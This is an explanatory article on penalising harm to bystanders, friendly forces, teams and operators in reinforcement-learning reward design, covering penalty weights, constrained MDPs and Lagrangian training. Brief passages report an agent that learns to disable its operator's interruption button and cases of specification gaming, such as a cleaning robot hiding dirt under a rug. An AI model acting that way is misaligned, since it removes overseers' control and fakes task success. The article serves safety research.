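# Specifying penalties for harm to bystanders and one's own side in reward design for autonomous agents

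## What a harm penalty is and whom it protects

A harm penalty is a term in an automated agent's objective that lowers the agent's score when its behaviour hurts someone the task gives it no reason to hurt. Engineers write such terms for delivery robots, self-driving cars, drones and simulated military units. Most of these systems learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number after each one, and shifts towards behaviour that earns higher totals. Harm needs its own term because a loss left out of the objective does not affect the score. Two courses of action that differ only in that loss get the same score, and a slightly faster course that causes the loss gets a better one.

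*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave the example that most later work repeats. A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase stands in the way. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. Amodei and colleagues wrote that an objective that covers one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment". A designer who thinks of the vase can subtract reward for breaking it, but a room holds many other things the robot could damage, and nobody lists them all.

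*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that people value and limited resources to spread among them. The agent's objective includes only some of these attributes. The paper proves that if the agent's optimisation settles anywhere, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the objective, and score higher, so the optimisation would not have settled. The proof assumes that all the attributes compete for the same resources. This is often false of safety, since a fast robot on an empty street hurts nobody. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the result unsurprising and add that the end state need not be bad. But where speed and safety do compete, the theorem indicates that optimising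 for speed alone will tend to reduce safety. Learning the objective from data instead of writing it by hand does not help much, since agents exploit gaps in both kinds of objective, as *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) points out.

### The vocabulary

Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, defines the basic terms, and a delivery robot will do to illustrate them. The robot's control program is the agent. The state is the information that describes its situation at one moment: where it stands, how much charge it has, who is nearby. An action is something it can do next, such as rolling forward or waiting. A policy is the rule that picks an action for each state, sometimes by chance with fixed probabilities. After each action the agent receives a reward, a single number, and the reward function is the rule that produces it. The return is the sum of the rewards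 over a whole run, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Training looks for the policy π with the largest expected return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r_{t+1}\right]$$

Two parts of this formula affect how much a harm counts. The first is the expectation, which averages over all possible outcomes, so a rare injury contributes only its size multiplied by its probability. The second is the discount factor, γ, which reduces the weight of delayed harm. With γ at 0.99, an injury that follows a careless action by a hundred steps counts for about 37% of its nominal size. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, a review of 19 papers on teaching cars to drive, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) leave out discounting when they work out what a reward function favours. They regard this as correct for tasks with a definite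 end, although nearly all the papers they reviewed use discounting to make training easier.

### The weight as a tolerated risk

The simplest reward with a harm penalty is

$$r_t = r^{\text{task}}_t - w\,h_t$$

where h is the amount of harm in that step and w is the penalty weight, a fixed number. Bista's reward for a network of drones that serve as flying phone masts has this shape, with separate weights on service quality, energy use, collisions and rule violations. All four sit in one sum, so a large enough saving of energy makes up for a collision.

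Suppose the delivery robot can go round by the pavement or cut across a road. The shortcut earns it 10 more than the pavement does, and injures someone with probability q. On average the shortcut is then worth 10 − wq more than the pavement, which is positive whenever q is below 10/w. With a weight of 100, the robot takes the shortcut at any risk below 10%. With a weight of 1,000 it takes it at any risk below 1%. (If an injury also costs the robot its 10, the break-even points drop slightly, to 9.1% and 0.99%.)

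At a crossing where the risk of injuring a pedestrian is 0.9%, the second robot will cut across every time. Over a thousand trips, it collects 10,000 in reward, injures nine people on average and incurs 9,000 in penalties, for a net reward of 1,000. Training has worked perfectly, because cutting across maximizes the reward it was given. By choosing the weight, the designer has set an acceptable chance of injuring a pedestrian, even if they would refuse to name one. To bring the tolerated risk down to one in a million, the weight would have to be ten million.

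The risk the robot tolerates depends only on the ratio of gain to weight. If the shortcut is worth 1 instead of 10, a weight of 100 is enough for a threshold of 1%, so the same weight allows a different risk at each crossing, depending on how much the robot gains there. Knox and colleagues do the same calculation for published driving rewards and call the break-even risk an indifference point.

### Harm to whom

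The formula does not specify whose harm to include in h. It should include harm to all non-targets, a varied group made up of everyone the task gives the agent no reason to harm.

Bystanders have no part in the task. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) reports the lawsuit of a parking attendant in Tempe, who alleges that a Starship Technologies robot knocked her to the ground in the autumn of 2023. A robot can also injure bystanders without touching them. In Tallinn on 26 October 2026, a Starship robot entered a pedestrian crossing against a red light, and a city bus driver braked sharply. The bus hit the robot and standing passengers fell. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in an incident database, reports the transport company's count of up to nine injured. Wilkins (2026), in *Delivery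 Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*, also gives nine. If h counts only the people a robot runs into, it is zero for this accident.

A heavier penalty might not have helped in Tallinn, whatever objective the robot runs on. Starship said the robot misread the signal because of night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the way the pedestrian and vehicle lights lined up. A robot that classifies a red light as green will compute a low q, and changing w will not correct the error.

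Friendly forces are people and units on the agent's side who are not working with it. They matter mostly in military settings, where much of the difficulty is recognising them. The agent's own team works close to it by design, so its members are constantly exposed to possible harm, and they may have accepted risks that bystanders have not. Whether an injury to them should therefore count for less is a moral question, and the penalty formula can represent any answer.

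The operator, who runs or supervises the agent, is a special case because the operator can usually stop it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a small grid world in which an agent has to pass through a warehouse corridor to reach its goal. Half the time, an interruption freezes the agent in the corridor so that it does not run into workers. A button off the direct route disables the interruption. The agent gets the highest reward by pressing the button, because it never reaches the goal if it is frozen. No one in the example wants to hurt the operator, but the reward function does not penalize removing the operator's control. An agent that injures its operator, or only shuts the operator out, also removes a protection that everyone else on the list relies on.

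Many reward functions squeeze all of this into one term called "damage" or "collision". Knox and colleagues object to that on two grounds. A collision penalty mixes harm to people, harm to objects and the repair bill for the agent's own vehicle, so a bent bumper and a broken leg enter the same number. And if the reward also has a term for repair costs, it counts the bumper twice. They suggest splitting the collision term into harm to humans and animals, harm to external objects, and repairs. The same can be done for people:

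$$r_t = r^{\text{task}}_t - w_{\text{by}}h^{\text{by}}_t - w_{\text{fr}}h^{\text{fr}}_t - w_{\text{team}}h^{\text{team}}_t - w_{\text{op}}h^{\text{op}}_t$$

with one weight each for bystanders, friendly forces, team and operator. The four weights may well come out equal. But somebody then has to decide that they are equal, and with a single damage term nobody decides anything. Separate terms also keep a falling total from hiding a rise in one group: an agent that learns to spare its own team by taking a route through a crowd can lower "damage" while it hurts more bystanders. Military policy has broad terms of its own. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a directive on weapons that can act without a human operator, aims to minimise failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". That may be a sensible phrase for a policy. As a quantity in a reward function,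 a bare count of such events would not distinguish a bystander from a member of the agent's own team.

### True reward, shaping reward and evaluation score

The literature often uses "reward" for three different numbers. The true reward expresses what the designer wants to happen, such as a parcel arriving without anyone getting hurt. A shaping reward is an extra reward that speeds up learning, such as a small bonus for each metre the agent moves closer to the door. People use the evaluation score to judge the agent after training.

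Shaping has a bad record when designers do it casually. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* recalls two of the classic cases: *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes a soccer robot that earned reward for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate, and a simulated bicycle that earned reward for moving towards a goal and rode in small circles for ever. There is a safe way to do it, which Ng and colleagues proved in 1999. Give every state a number φ, say minus the distance to the goal, and for each move from state s to state s′ add

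$$F = \gamma\,\varphi(s') - \varphi(s)$$

This stops the bicycle from circling for reward. Without discounting, the rider loses on the far side of the circle whatever it gains on the near side, so a closed loop adds up to zero. The best policy is the same with F as without it.

Confusing shaping with the true reward is a particular problem for harm, because a shaping reward can be mistaken for a harm penalty. Several of the driving papers that Knox and colleagues reviewed reward the car for keeping its distance from other vehicles or penalize it for changing lanes. These terms score how the car drives, not whether anyone is injured, although they look like safety terms. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving over to give room to someone behaving erratically. Of the 19 papers, 13 clearly used shaping. Knox and colleagues studied eight of those in detail, and none separated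 the shaping from the true reward.

Evaluation needs a separate score for a similar reason. Leike and colleagues gave each of their test worlds a visible reward and a hidden score that the agent never receives. In one world, the agent gets 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step, and a box stands on the short route. The hidden score also takes off 5 if the agent leaves the box against a wall and 10 if it leaves it in a corner, where it can never be moved back. Two standard learning algorithms did well on the visible reward in these worlds and poorly on the hidden scores. The hidden score also trades harm against time. Leaving the box against a wall lowers it by as much as taking five extra steps, and an agent that harmlessly stands still until time runs out scores below one that wedges the box and reaches the goal.

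*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) defines all the quantities separately for one small problem, which makes it easy to see how they can differ. A robot on a five-by-five grid should carry four patches of dirt to a bin. Its reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts cells without visible dirt, so covering a patch with a rug earns as much as picking it up. Shaping of the safe kind guides the robot towards the dirt and the bin. The true reward, which the robot never receives, counts deliveries to the bin. One agent was trained with only the sensor reward and the shaping. A second agent also received a penalty of 2 for each patch it covered, and for dirt it was still carrying at the end. Both finished with 23 on the sensor, but the first made 0 deliveries and the second made 2, a difference that the sensor reward alone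 would not have revealed.

It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the penalty. The second agent also trained for longer, and half of each of its training batches came from recordings of cleaning without hiding dirt. In an earlier version, the program gradually overwrote those recordings, and the agent's results slid back towards their old level with the penalty still in force. The penalty removed the incentive to hide dirt, but the agent seems to have needed examples to learn what to do instead. The final figures also come from one run of each agent on a single layout.

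A harm penalty belongs in the true reward, and the evaluation should report unweighted harm separately for each group of people. Bista similarly tells experimenters to list collisions and violations next to total reward. Total reward alone can hide harm, as it does for the robot at the crossing, which earns a good total of 1,000 over a thousand trips in which nine people are hurt.

Designers may accept all of this and still disagree about what to do with h. Some keep it in the reward as a penalty and concentrate on getting the weight right. Others track it separately from the reward and set a limit on expected harm, which turns the task into a constrained Markov decision process. A third group wants to rule out certain harms whatever the reward, either by removing the action or by leaving the decision to a person. Still others, following a proposal by Amodei and colleagues to penalise "change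 to the environment", doubt that anyone can list the harms in advance and would penalise the agent's side effects in general. These groups disagree about what counts as harm, how to weigh one loss against another, what agents do when the weight changes, and whether a penalty still works in a situation its designer didn't anticipate.

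## The view that harm should carry a price in the reward

Subtracting a penalty from the reward is common practice, and Massiani, Heim and colleagues note in *Safe Value Functions* that engineers tend to treat its size as a rule of thumb. People who defend the practice on principle start from the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton stated in 2004. On this view, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of one number that the agent receives step by step. Delivering a parcel without hurting anyone is a goal, so if the hypothesis holds, some reward function captures it, and the designer only has to find the right penalty for the harm.

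Murphy (2024) remarks in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by a goal. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives a reading that makes it trivially true, in which the goal is one particular policy that always picks the same action in the same state. A reward of +1 for that action and −1 for any other expresses this goal. But to write this reward down, the designer must already know what the robot should do in every state, which would make training it unnecessary.

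### The argument from consistent choice

A more useful reading treats a goal as a ranking of outcomes and of gambles between them. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) ask which conditions such a ranking must meet for a reward to reproduce it. They begin with the four axioms of expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. Completeness means that, of any two options, either one ranks higher or they rank equally. Transitivity means that if one option ranks at least as high as a second, and the second at least as high as a third, then the first ranks at least as high as the third. Independence means that two options keep their order when both are mixed with the same chance of a third. Continuity means that for any good, middling and bad option, some gamble between the good and the bad ranks equally with the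 middling one. A ranking obeys all four axioms if and only if it orders options by their average utility, where utility is a number assigned to each outcome.

For harm, most of the work falls to continuity. Let the good outcome be an early parcel, the middling one a late parcel, and the bad one an injured pedestrian. By continuity there is a probability q at which the designer is indifferent between a late parcel for certain and a gamble that brings an injury with probability q and an early parcel otherwise. Then

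$$(1-q)\,(u_{\text{early}} - u_{\text{late}}) = q\,(u_{\text{late}} - u_{\text{injury}})$$

If q is one in a million, the injury is 999,999 times as bad as the early parcel is good, with both measured relative to the late parcel. That number is an exchange rate, which is how much of one loss or gain counts as equal to a unit of another. Any consistent ranking contains an exchange rate, even before anybody writes down a penalty weight. The only exception is a ranking that puts the gamble below the late parcel for every q above zero, and a robot built on that ranking would never leave the depot if the trip carried any risk of injury.

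Using different exchange rates in different places also leads to avoidable injuries. Suppose a company lets its robots use any crossing where the risk of injury is below 0.1% per trip. This rule permits crossing B, which gains 1 per trip at a risk of 0.09%, but forbids crossing C, which gains 10 at a risk of 0.11%. A thousand trips over B bring in 1,000 and injure 0.9 people on average, while 800 trips over C would bring in 8,000 and injure 0.88. The company could have had more deliveries and slightly fewer injuries, and it would have found this out by applying the same penalty per injury at both crossings.

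A similar argument covers the separate weights for bystanders, friendly forces, the agent's team and its operator. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, recount a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose each person's preferences and the designer's overall ranking all follow utility functions, and the designer is indifferent between two gambles whenever each person's expected utility is the same in both. Then the overall utility must be a weighted sum of the individual ones. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so it can't settle whether a team member's injury counts for less than a bystander's. A designer can also reject the indifference condition, and will if they think one accident injuring all four groups is worse than four accidents injuring one group each, since each group's expected harm is the same in both cases.

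The four axioms yield a utility for a whole run, but a learning agent needs a reward at every step. A designer can always define the reward for a step as the change in utility it brings, but that change may depend on everything that happened before. Bowling and colleagues therefore add a fifth axiom. When the same step precedes two possible futures, the gap in value between them may shrink only by a factor, called the discount, that depends on that step. They prove that a ranking has a Markov reward, meaning one that depends only on the latest step, if and only if it satisfies all five axioms. A version of the proof exists in Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically.

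There is also a practical argument, which probably persuades more engineers than the axioms do: a penalty inside the reward requires no change to the learning algorithm. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) argue in *ROSARL* that methods with a separate signal for harm need a new learning objective, and that the signal can be as hard to design as a reward. They think a better reward function would be simpler.

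### How large the price must be

None of this determines how large the penalty should be. One way to set it is to ask people how they would trade harm against task success, which is awkward even for trivial damage. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) quotes earlier researchers on the difficulty of "putting a meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall". Another way is to find a penalty so large that no task reward could make the harm worthwhile. That penalty can be calculated without judging how bad the harm is.

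In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) use the example of a car approaching a pedestrian. At some point the car is going too fast to stop in time, although it has not hit anyone yet. They call such a state irrecoverable and assume that harm follows within H steps of entering one. The engineer has to specify only the violations, such as collisions, and not the states that inevitably lead to them. Once a violation occurs, the agent stays in the violating state and receives a reward of −C at every later step.

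The size of C follows from comparing the best case for a dangerous action with the worst case for a safe one. After a dangerous action, the agent can collect at most the highest task reward, r_max, for H steps, and then receives −C for ever. Adding up the discounted rewards gives at most

$$\frac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^{H}) - C\gamma^{H}}{1-\gamma}$$

After a safe action the agent can avoid violations for ever, so it collects at least the lowest task reward in each step, for a total of r_min/(1−γ). The safe action is always better if the first total is below the second, which rearranges to

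$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

With task rewards between 0 and 1, the right-hand side is 1/γ^H − 1. The last column of the table gives C/(1−γ), which is the endless stream of penalties expressed as a single sum at the moment of the violation.

| Discount factor γ | Steps to harm H | Penalty per step C | Equivalent single sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.73 | 173 |
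| 0.9 | 100 | about 37,600 | about 376,000 |

At a discount factor of 0.99 these numbers are modest, since the agent can earn at most 100 from the task. At 0.9 it can earn at most 10, and the penalty has to be about 37,600 times that. The harm to the pedestrian is the same in all three rows, but the penalty has to offset how much discounting shrinks it, and a hundred steps at 0.9 leave only about 0.003% of it. Lowering the discount factor to speed up training without raising the penalty may therefore make the agent dangerous, even though the discount factor doesn't look like a safety setting.

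The proof also assumes that every action has a certain outcome, which is not true in traffic. In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues sketch a version that allows for chance. An action counts as dangerous if even the best later behaviour leaves a probability of harm of at least p, and any dangerous action leads to harm within H steps with probability at least q. The formula for the penalty C then has qγ^H − p in the denominator, so it yields a usable penalty only if q is clearly larger than p. But they also remark that q cannot exceed p, and if that always held, no penalty would be large enough. The sketch does work when actions fall into two well-separated groups. If safe actions carry a risk below 1% and dangerous ones bring harm within ten steps at least half the time, the penalty at a discount factor of 0.99 is about 1.24, compared with 0.11 when outcomes are certain. In traffic, risks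 vary continuously, so raising the penalty also lowers the value of actions just on the safe side of the threshold, and the guarantee no longer holds.

Thomas and colleagues built an agent that learns a model of its surroundings, predicts ten steps ahead and recalculates C after every episode from the lowest and highest rewards it has received. They tested it on four simulated walking robots, with five runs each. A violation meant falling over or, for one robot, touching the ground with its head. The agent got as much reward as the safe-learning methods they compared it with, or more, with a fraction of the violations. The violations in these tests harmed only the robot itself. Ten steps is also a guess at H, and if a violation becomes unavoidable earlier than that, the formula gives too small a penalty.

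### The Minmax penalty

Nangue Tasse and colleagues set out to find the Minmax penalty, their name for the smallest penalty that makes the best policy also the safest one, regardless of the task's rewards. Their setting has no discounting, and every episode ends in either a safe goal or an unsafe state. They define a safe policy as one that minimizes the probability of ending in an unsafe state.

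Their formula needs two properties of the environment. The diameter D is the largest expected number of steps before an episode ends, over all starting states and all policies that are certain to end it. Controllability, written κ below (the paper uses C), measures how much the agent's choices matter for safety. To compute it, take two policies and find the state from which their chances of ending safely differ most, then look for the pair of policies for which this difference is smallest. Read literally, the definition gives zero whenever two policies are equally safe, so it makes sense only for policies that differ in safety. The penalty is then

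$$\bar{R}_{\min} = \min\left\{R_{\min},\; (R_{\min}-R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{\kappa}\right\}$$

where R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest task rewards for a step. The logic is that of the delivery robot at the crossing. There the tolerated risk was the gain divided by the penalty weight. Here a riskier policy can gain at most about (R_max − R_min)D on the task, it adds at least κ to the chance of harm, and dividing one by the other gives a penalty that no gain can outweigh. As κ approaches zero, the penalty grows without limit.

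A small example, the chain-walk, illustrates the formula. The agent starts in a state with two actions. One leads to a middle state and from there to the goal. The other leads straight to an unsafe state, where the episode ends. Every step gives a reward of −1. If entering the unsafe state also gives only −1, the agent's best choice is to enter it, because that takes one step and reaching the goal takes two. The diameter is 2 and κ is 1, so the formula gives a penalty of −2. With any harsher penalty, the agent goes to the goal.

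If each move instead goes wrong a quarter of the time, the agent's choice at the start has the opposite effect with that probability, and a failed move in the middle state leaves the agent there. The diameter is still 2, κ falls to 0.5, and the formula gives −4. The true threshold is −2.33, because reaching the goal through the middle state takes 2.33 steps on average, and any harsher penalty makes the safe choice better. The formula's penalty is therefore harsher than necessary here, although the 2023 paper claims to prove that every milder penalty gives an unsafe policy.

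Later versions are more careful. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024), a workshop poster on the same work, gives lower and upper bounds on the true Minmax penalty, both of which depend on diameter and controllability. It also states that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for large problems in general. The abstract of *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) offers a recipe for setting the penalty during training but no exact bound. The recipe was also in the 2023 paper and is arguably the more useful part.

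The agent tracks the lowest and highest values it has so far estimated for any state, where a state's value is the reward the agent expects to collect from there on. When it enters an unsafe state, it receives the lowest minus the highest instead of the usual reward. This formula omits κ, but accidents partly make up for that because each one lowers the agent's value estimates and so increases the next penalty. On the chain-walk with a quarter of moves going wrong, the penalty starts at 1, and with exact values instead of noisy estimates it climbs to 1.33, 1.58 and 1.77 and approaches 2.33, the true threshold. The agent therefore finds the right penalty by having accidents, which is acceptable in a simulator but would not be on a pavement.

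Nangue Tasse and colleagues first tested the method on a small grid with a goal, a wall and a patch of lava. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for each step, and random actions replaced a quarter of its own. They compared the learned penalty with fixed penalties from 0 to −5, averaging the results over 70 runs of 10,000 episodes. Agents with small fixed penalties ended up in the lava, and those with large ones took longer to learn. The learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. It also became harsher as the share of random actions rose from zero to half, within a range of roughly −1.25 to −2.75.

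The harder test used Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks from OpenAI. A simple robot had to reach a goal among obstacles, with up to 1,000 steps per episode and ten runs per method. One comparison method used an ordinary reward with a fixed penalty of 1 for a collision. Two others tracked collisions as harm, separately from the reward, with the limit set to zero. All three earned high rewards but took short, risky routes and kept crashing fairly often. The agent with the learned penalty crashed far less often but earned less reward, partly because the task reward favours moving straight towards the goal. In another task, with one large obstacle and five runs, adding random actions had little effect on the failure rate.

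These results support including a penalty for harm in the reward, but the test favours the method. The researchers altered Safety Gym so that the first collision ends the episode, and they acknowledge that their theory covers only harm that does so. It doesn't cover a delivery robot that knocks someone over and drives on. Ending the episode at the first injury would bring this case within the theory, but then nothing the robot did afterwards would count. The researchers also acknowledge that the method treats all harm as equally bad, so that breaking a vase is as bad as hitting a baby, and they suggest weights for different degrees of harm as future work. Someone would again have to decide how much weight each harm gets.

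### Why too high a price slows learning

Any penalty above the threshold makes the best policy safe, but large penalties make that policy harder for the agent to find. Setting a very large penalty therefore does not guarantee that the trained agent will be safe.

With a penalty weight of 1,000 and a 0.9% risk of injury at the crossing, the delivery robot gains 10 over the pavement almost every time it crosses and loses 990 when there is an accident, so crossing is worth 1 more on average. Suppose the robot moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result, as the agent in the lava grid did. If the estimate starts at 10, a single accident lowers it to −90, and it then takes 22 uneventful crossings to rise above zero. Since the robot now prefers the pavement, it makes those crossings only when it explores at random. This doesn't harm pedestrians, but the same thing happens at a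 narrow doorway that the robot has to pass through to do its job, where one early bump can make the robot avoid it for a long time.

Averaging over more trials helps, but it can take a great many. Results at the crossing vary with a standard deviation of about 94, so the robot needs roughly 9,000 crossings to estimate the average to within 1. With ten times the weight and a tenth of the risk, the average is still 1, but the robot needs about 90,000 crossings. Neural networks add another difficulty. Thomas and colleagues, for instance, train theirs to reduce the squared error of its value estimates. With the penalty in the last row of the table, a 1% error in the value of a collision is nearly 3,800, while the whole task is worth at most 10. Errors of that size can easily hide the differences between good routes. Thomas and colleagues found that a larger C led to fewer violations but slower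 learning of the task.

### Aims that no single reward can express

Critics of the reward hypothesis have proved that some intelligible aims have no equivalent Markov reward, though they do not dispute that penalties often work.

Abel and colleagues supply the simplest case of a task that no reward based on the current step can express. Suppose a robot passes people in two corridors, and the designer wants it to keep to the same side in both so that people know what to expect. Either side is acceptable. A reward that makes always-left and always-right both optimal must make the two sides equally good in each corridor, so keeping left in one corridor and right in the other is optimal too. Abel and colleagues prove that each of three broad ways of stating a task includes tasks that no such reward can express, and they give efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward or establish that none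 exists.

Skalse and Abate reach a more general result for agents with several objectives. Such an agent might have separate rewards for speed and the safety of each group of people, and a rule that ranks policies by how well they do on all of them. If any single Markov reward reproduces that ranking, then a weighted sum of the separate rewards does too. This is Harsanyi's theorem again. It supports anyone who already accepts a price on harm, but Skalse and Abate take it to show how little a price can express, because many reasonable rankings are not weighted sums. Except in degenerate cases, a single reward cannot reproduce a harm limit, a rule that judges a policy by the group it serves worst, or a lexicographic order in which speed counts only between policies that tie on harm.

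Nangue Tasse and colleagues' success in getting agents to put safety first with a single reward is compatible with Skalse and Abate's result. The Minmax penalty makes the best policy a safe one, while Skalse and Abate ask for a reward that ranks all policies correctly, including the bad ones. They concede that a reward can make any policy optimal if that policy always picks the same action in the same state. But they argue that training in a complicated environment seldom reaches the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training might produce. This seems right for harm, because most of the agents that engineers choose between are flawed, and a reward that is correct only at the optimum may give the wrong one the highest score.

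Limits on harm also break the axioms, as an example from Bowling and colleagues shows when adapted to the delivery robot. Suppose the limit is a 0.5% risk of injury per trip. Route A gains 3 at a risk of 0.4%, and route B gains 10 at a risk of 0.9%, so the designer prefers A because B exceeds the limit. If a coin is tossed before each trip and the robot stays in the depot on tails, the risks halve to 0.2% and 0.45%. Both routes are now within the limit, so the designer prefers B. Under the independence axiom, a coin toss should never reverse a preference. A defender of prices would call the reversal inconsistent, since what the robot does on heads should not depend on what would have happened on tails. A defender of limits can answer that any budget works this way, with quiet days leaving room for riskier ones. Mathematics alone seems unable to decide between them.

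Attitudes to risk pose a different problem. The penalty is linear in the number of accidents, so one certain accident and an even chance of two or none carry the same expected penalty. A designer can make nine injuries in a single step count for more than nine times one injury, because the reward for a step can be any function of that step. But Skalse and Abate show that a Markov reward cannot apply a nonlinear penalty like this to the total number of injuries over a run. They also describe modal tasks, where the aim concerns what an agent could do as well as what it does, such as always being able to return to where it started. Typically no Markov reward captures these tasks either.

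*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning (2024)* makes the philosophical objection that accepting the reward hypothesis means accepting that all values are comparable and share a common measure. Some people think that a broken leg and a late parcel have no common measure. They reject completeness or continuity, so they will not be persuaded by the argument that these axioms imply an exchange rate. The mathematics can work without those axioms. In 1953, for example, Melvin Hausner dropped continuity and obtained utilities with several dimensions instead of a single number.

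Many of the counterexamples can be fixed by giving the agent a memory. If the state records which side the robot took in the first corridor, an ordinary reward can penalise switching. Bowling and colleagues make the same point about penalties for variable results. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) apply the idea to limits on harm. They build the safety constraint into the state and reshape the reward to match, after which any standard learning algorithm will run. This makes the state larger and changes the aim somewhat. Their method is meant to satisfy the constraint in every run, with probability one, whereas a limit on expected harm lets one run exceed the limit as long as others stay far enough below it.

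## The view that harm should have a limit instead of a price

A designer who doesn't want to put a price on an injury can record harm separately and cap it, which makes the task a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). The agent then collects as much task reward as it can without going over the cap:

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{C_k}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}c^{k}_{t+1}\right]\le d_k,\qquad k=1,\dots,K$$

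Here J is the expected return from the task alone, each c is a harm cost, and each d is the corresponding limit. With K = 4, bystanders, friendly forces, the agent's team and its operator each have a separate limit. Discounting reduces the weight of delayed harm, as it does inside a reward. If every run has a fixed length, a designer can leave harm undiscounted, as Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel did in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020).

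For the delivery robot at the crossing, the shortcut earns 10 more than the pavement and injures someone on 0.9% of trips. If the limit is five injuries per thousand trips, the robot can't always take the shortcut, because that would injure nine, but never taking it would give up the whole gain. The best policy takes the shortcut on five trips out of nine, chosen at random, which uses up the limit exactly.

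People can argue about a limit without knowing how the robot works. A city council can read "five injuries per thousand trips" and reject it, and trip records show whether the company keeps to it. A penalty weight of 1,000 doesn't commit the company to any particular number of injuries. Injuries could double after the robot moves to a busier district, even if the weight stays the same. Strict limits are hard to check, however. To be 95% confident that a robot injures fewer than one person per million trips, an auditor needs about three million trips without an injury.

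The limit still implies an exchange rate. At this crossing the robot gives up 10 in reward to avoid 0.009 injuries, or about 1,111 per injury. If the shortcut were worth 100, the same limit would imply about 11,111 per injury. A designer can set either the price or the amount of harm allowed, and finds out the other afterwards. A single limit for the whole fleet implies the same price everywhere, so it avoids the waste that came from judging crossings B and C separately.

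### How training finds the price

The usual way to solve a CMDP is the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit back into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, the Lagrange multiplier:

$$\max_\pi\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\; J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big)$$

If harm exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, and a large enough λ makes the total arbitrarily low. The policy can avoid this only by keeping harm within the limit. Once harm is below the limit, λ = 0 gives the lowest total, which leaves only the task reward. With λ held fixed, the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc, so any standard algorithm can be used.

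The training procedure alternates between the two halves. It improves the policy a little, measures the harm, and then moves the multiplier:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\{0,\;\lambda_k+K_I\,(J_C(\pi_k)-d)\}$$

Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) show in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the best λ for a fixed policy is zero when the policy's harm is just below the limit and the largest allowed value when it is just above. Jumping straight to the best λ each time would therefore make the agent switch abruptly between no penalty and the maximum one.

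Small steps cause a different problem, which the crossing example illustrates. Suppose each round has 1,000 simulated trips. The trainer adds 100 to λ for every injury above five and subtracts 100 for every injury below five. The robot then raises its share of shortcut trips by 5 percentage points for each point of reward that crossing gains after the penalty, or lowers it by 5 for each point that crossing loses. At the start, the robot always crosses and λ is zero. The table shows average injuries and λ after each update, first under this rule and then under one with an extra term.

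| Round | Injuries, plain rule | λ, plain rule | Injuries, extra term | λ, extra term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 400 | 9.0 | 1,200 |
| 3 | 9.0 | 1,200 | 7.1 | 1,390 |
| 5 | 6.8 | 1,740 | 5.4 | 1,170 |
| 6 | 4.2 | 1,670 | 5.1 | 1,130 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 960 | 5.0 | 1,110 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 470 | 5.0 | 1,110 |
| 12 | 8.3 | 910 | 5.0 | 1,110 |

Under the plain rule, λ passes the break-even value of 1,111 only in round 3, and the robot then starts to use the shortcut less. By round 6 it is within the limit, but λ is still near its peak, so the robot keeps avoiding the shortcut until it injures almost nobody. Then λ falls too far and the injuries return. Because λ is a running total of past excesses, it grows as long as harm is above the limit and peaks about when harm has come down to it. Stooke and colleagues recognised this quarter-cycle lag from control engineering, where it is typical of a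 badly tuned controller that responds only to accumulated error.

Over a full cycle, the excesses and shortfalls cancel, so the robot meets its limit on average but breaks it in about half the rounds. That matters because a company deploys only one policy from the cycle. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) raise this problem for large models in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, because nobody can simply average successive versions of a large model into one.

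The extra term comes from PID control (proportional, integral, derivative), which engineers use in cruise control, among other things. Stooke and colleagues set

$$\lambda_k=\max\{0,\;K_P\,\Delta_k+K_I\,I_k+K_D\,\partial_k\}$$

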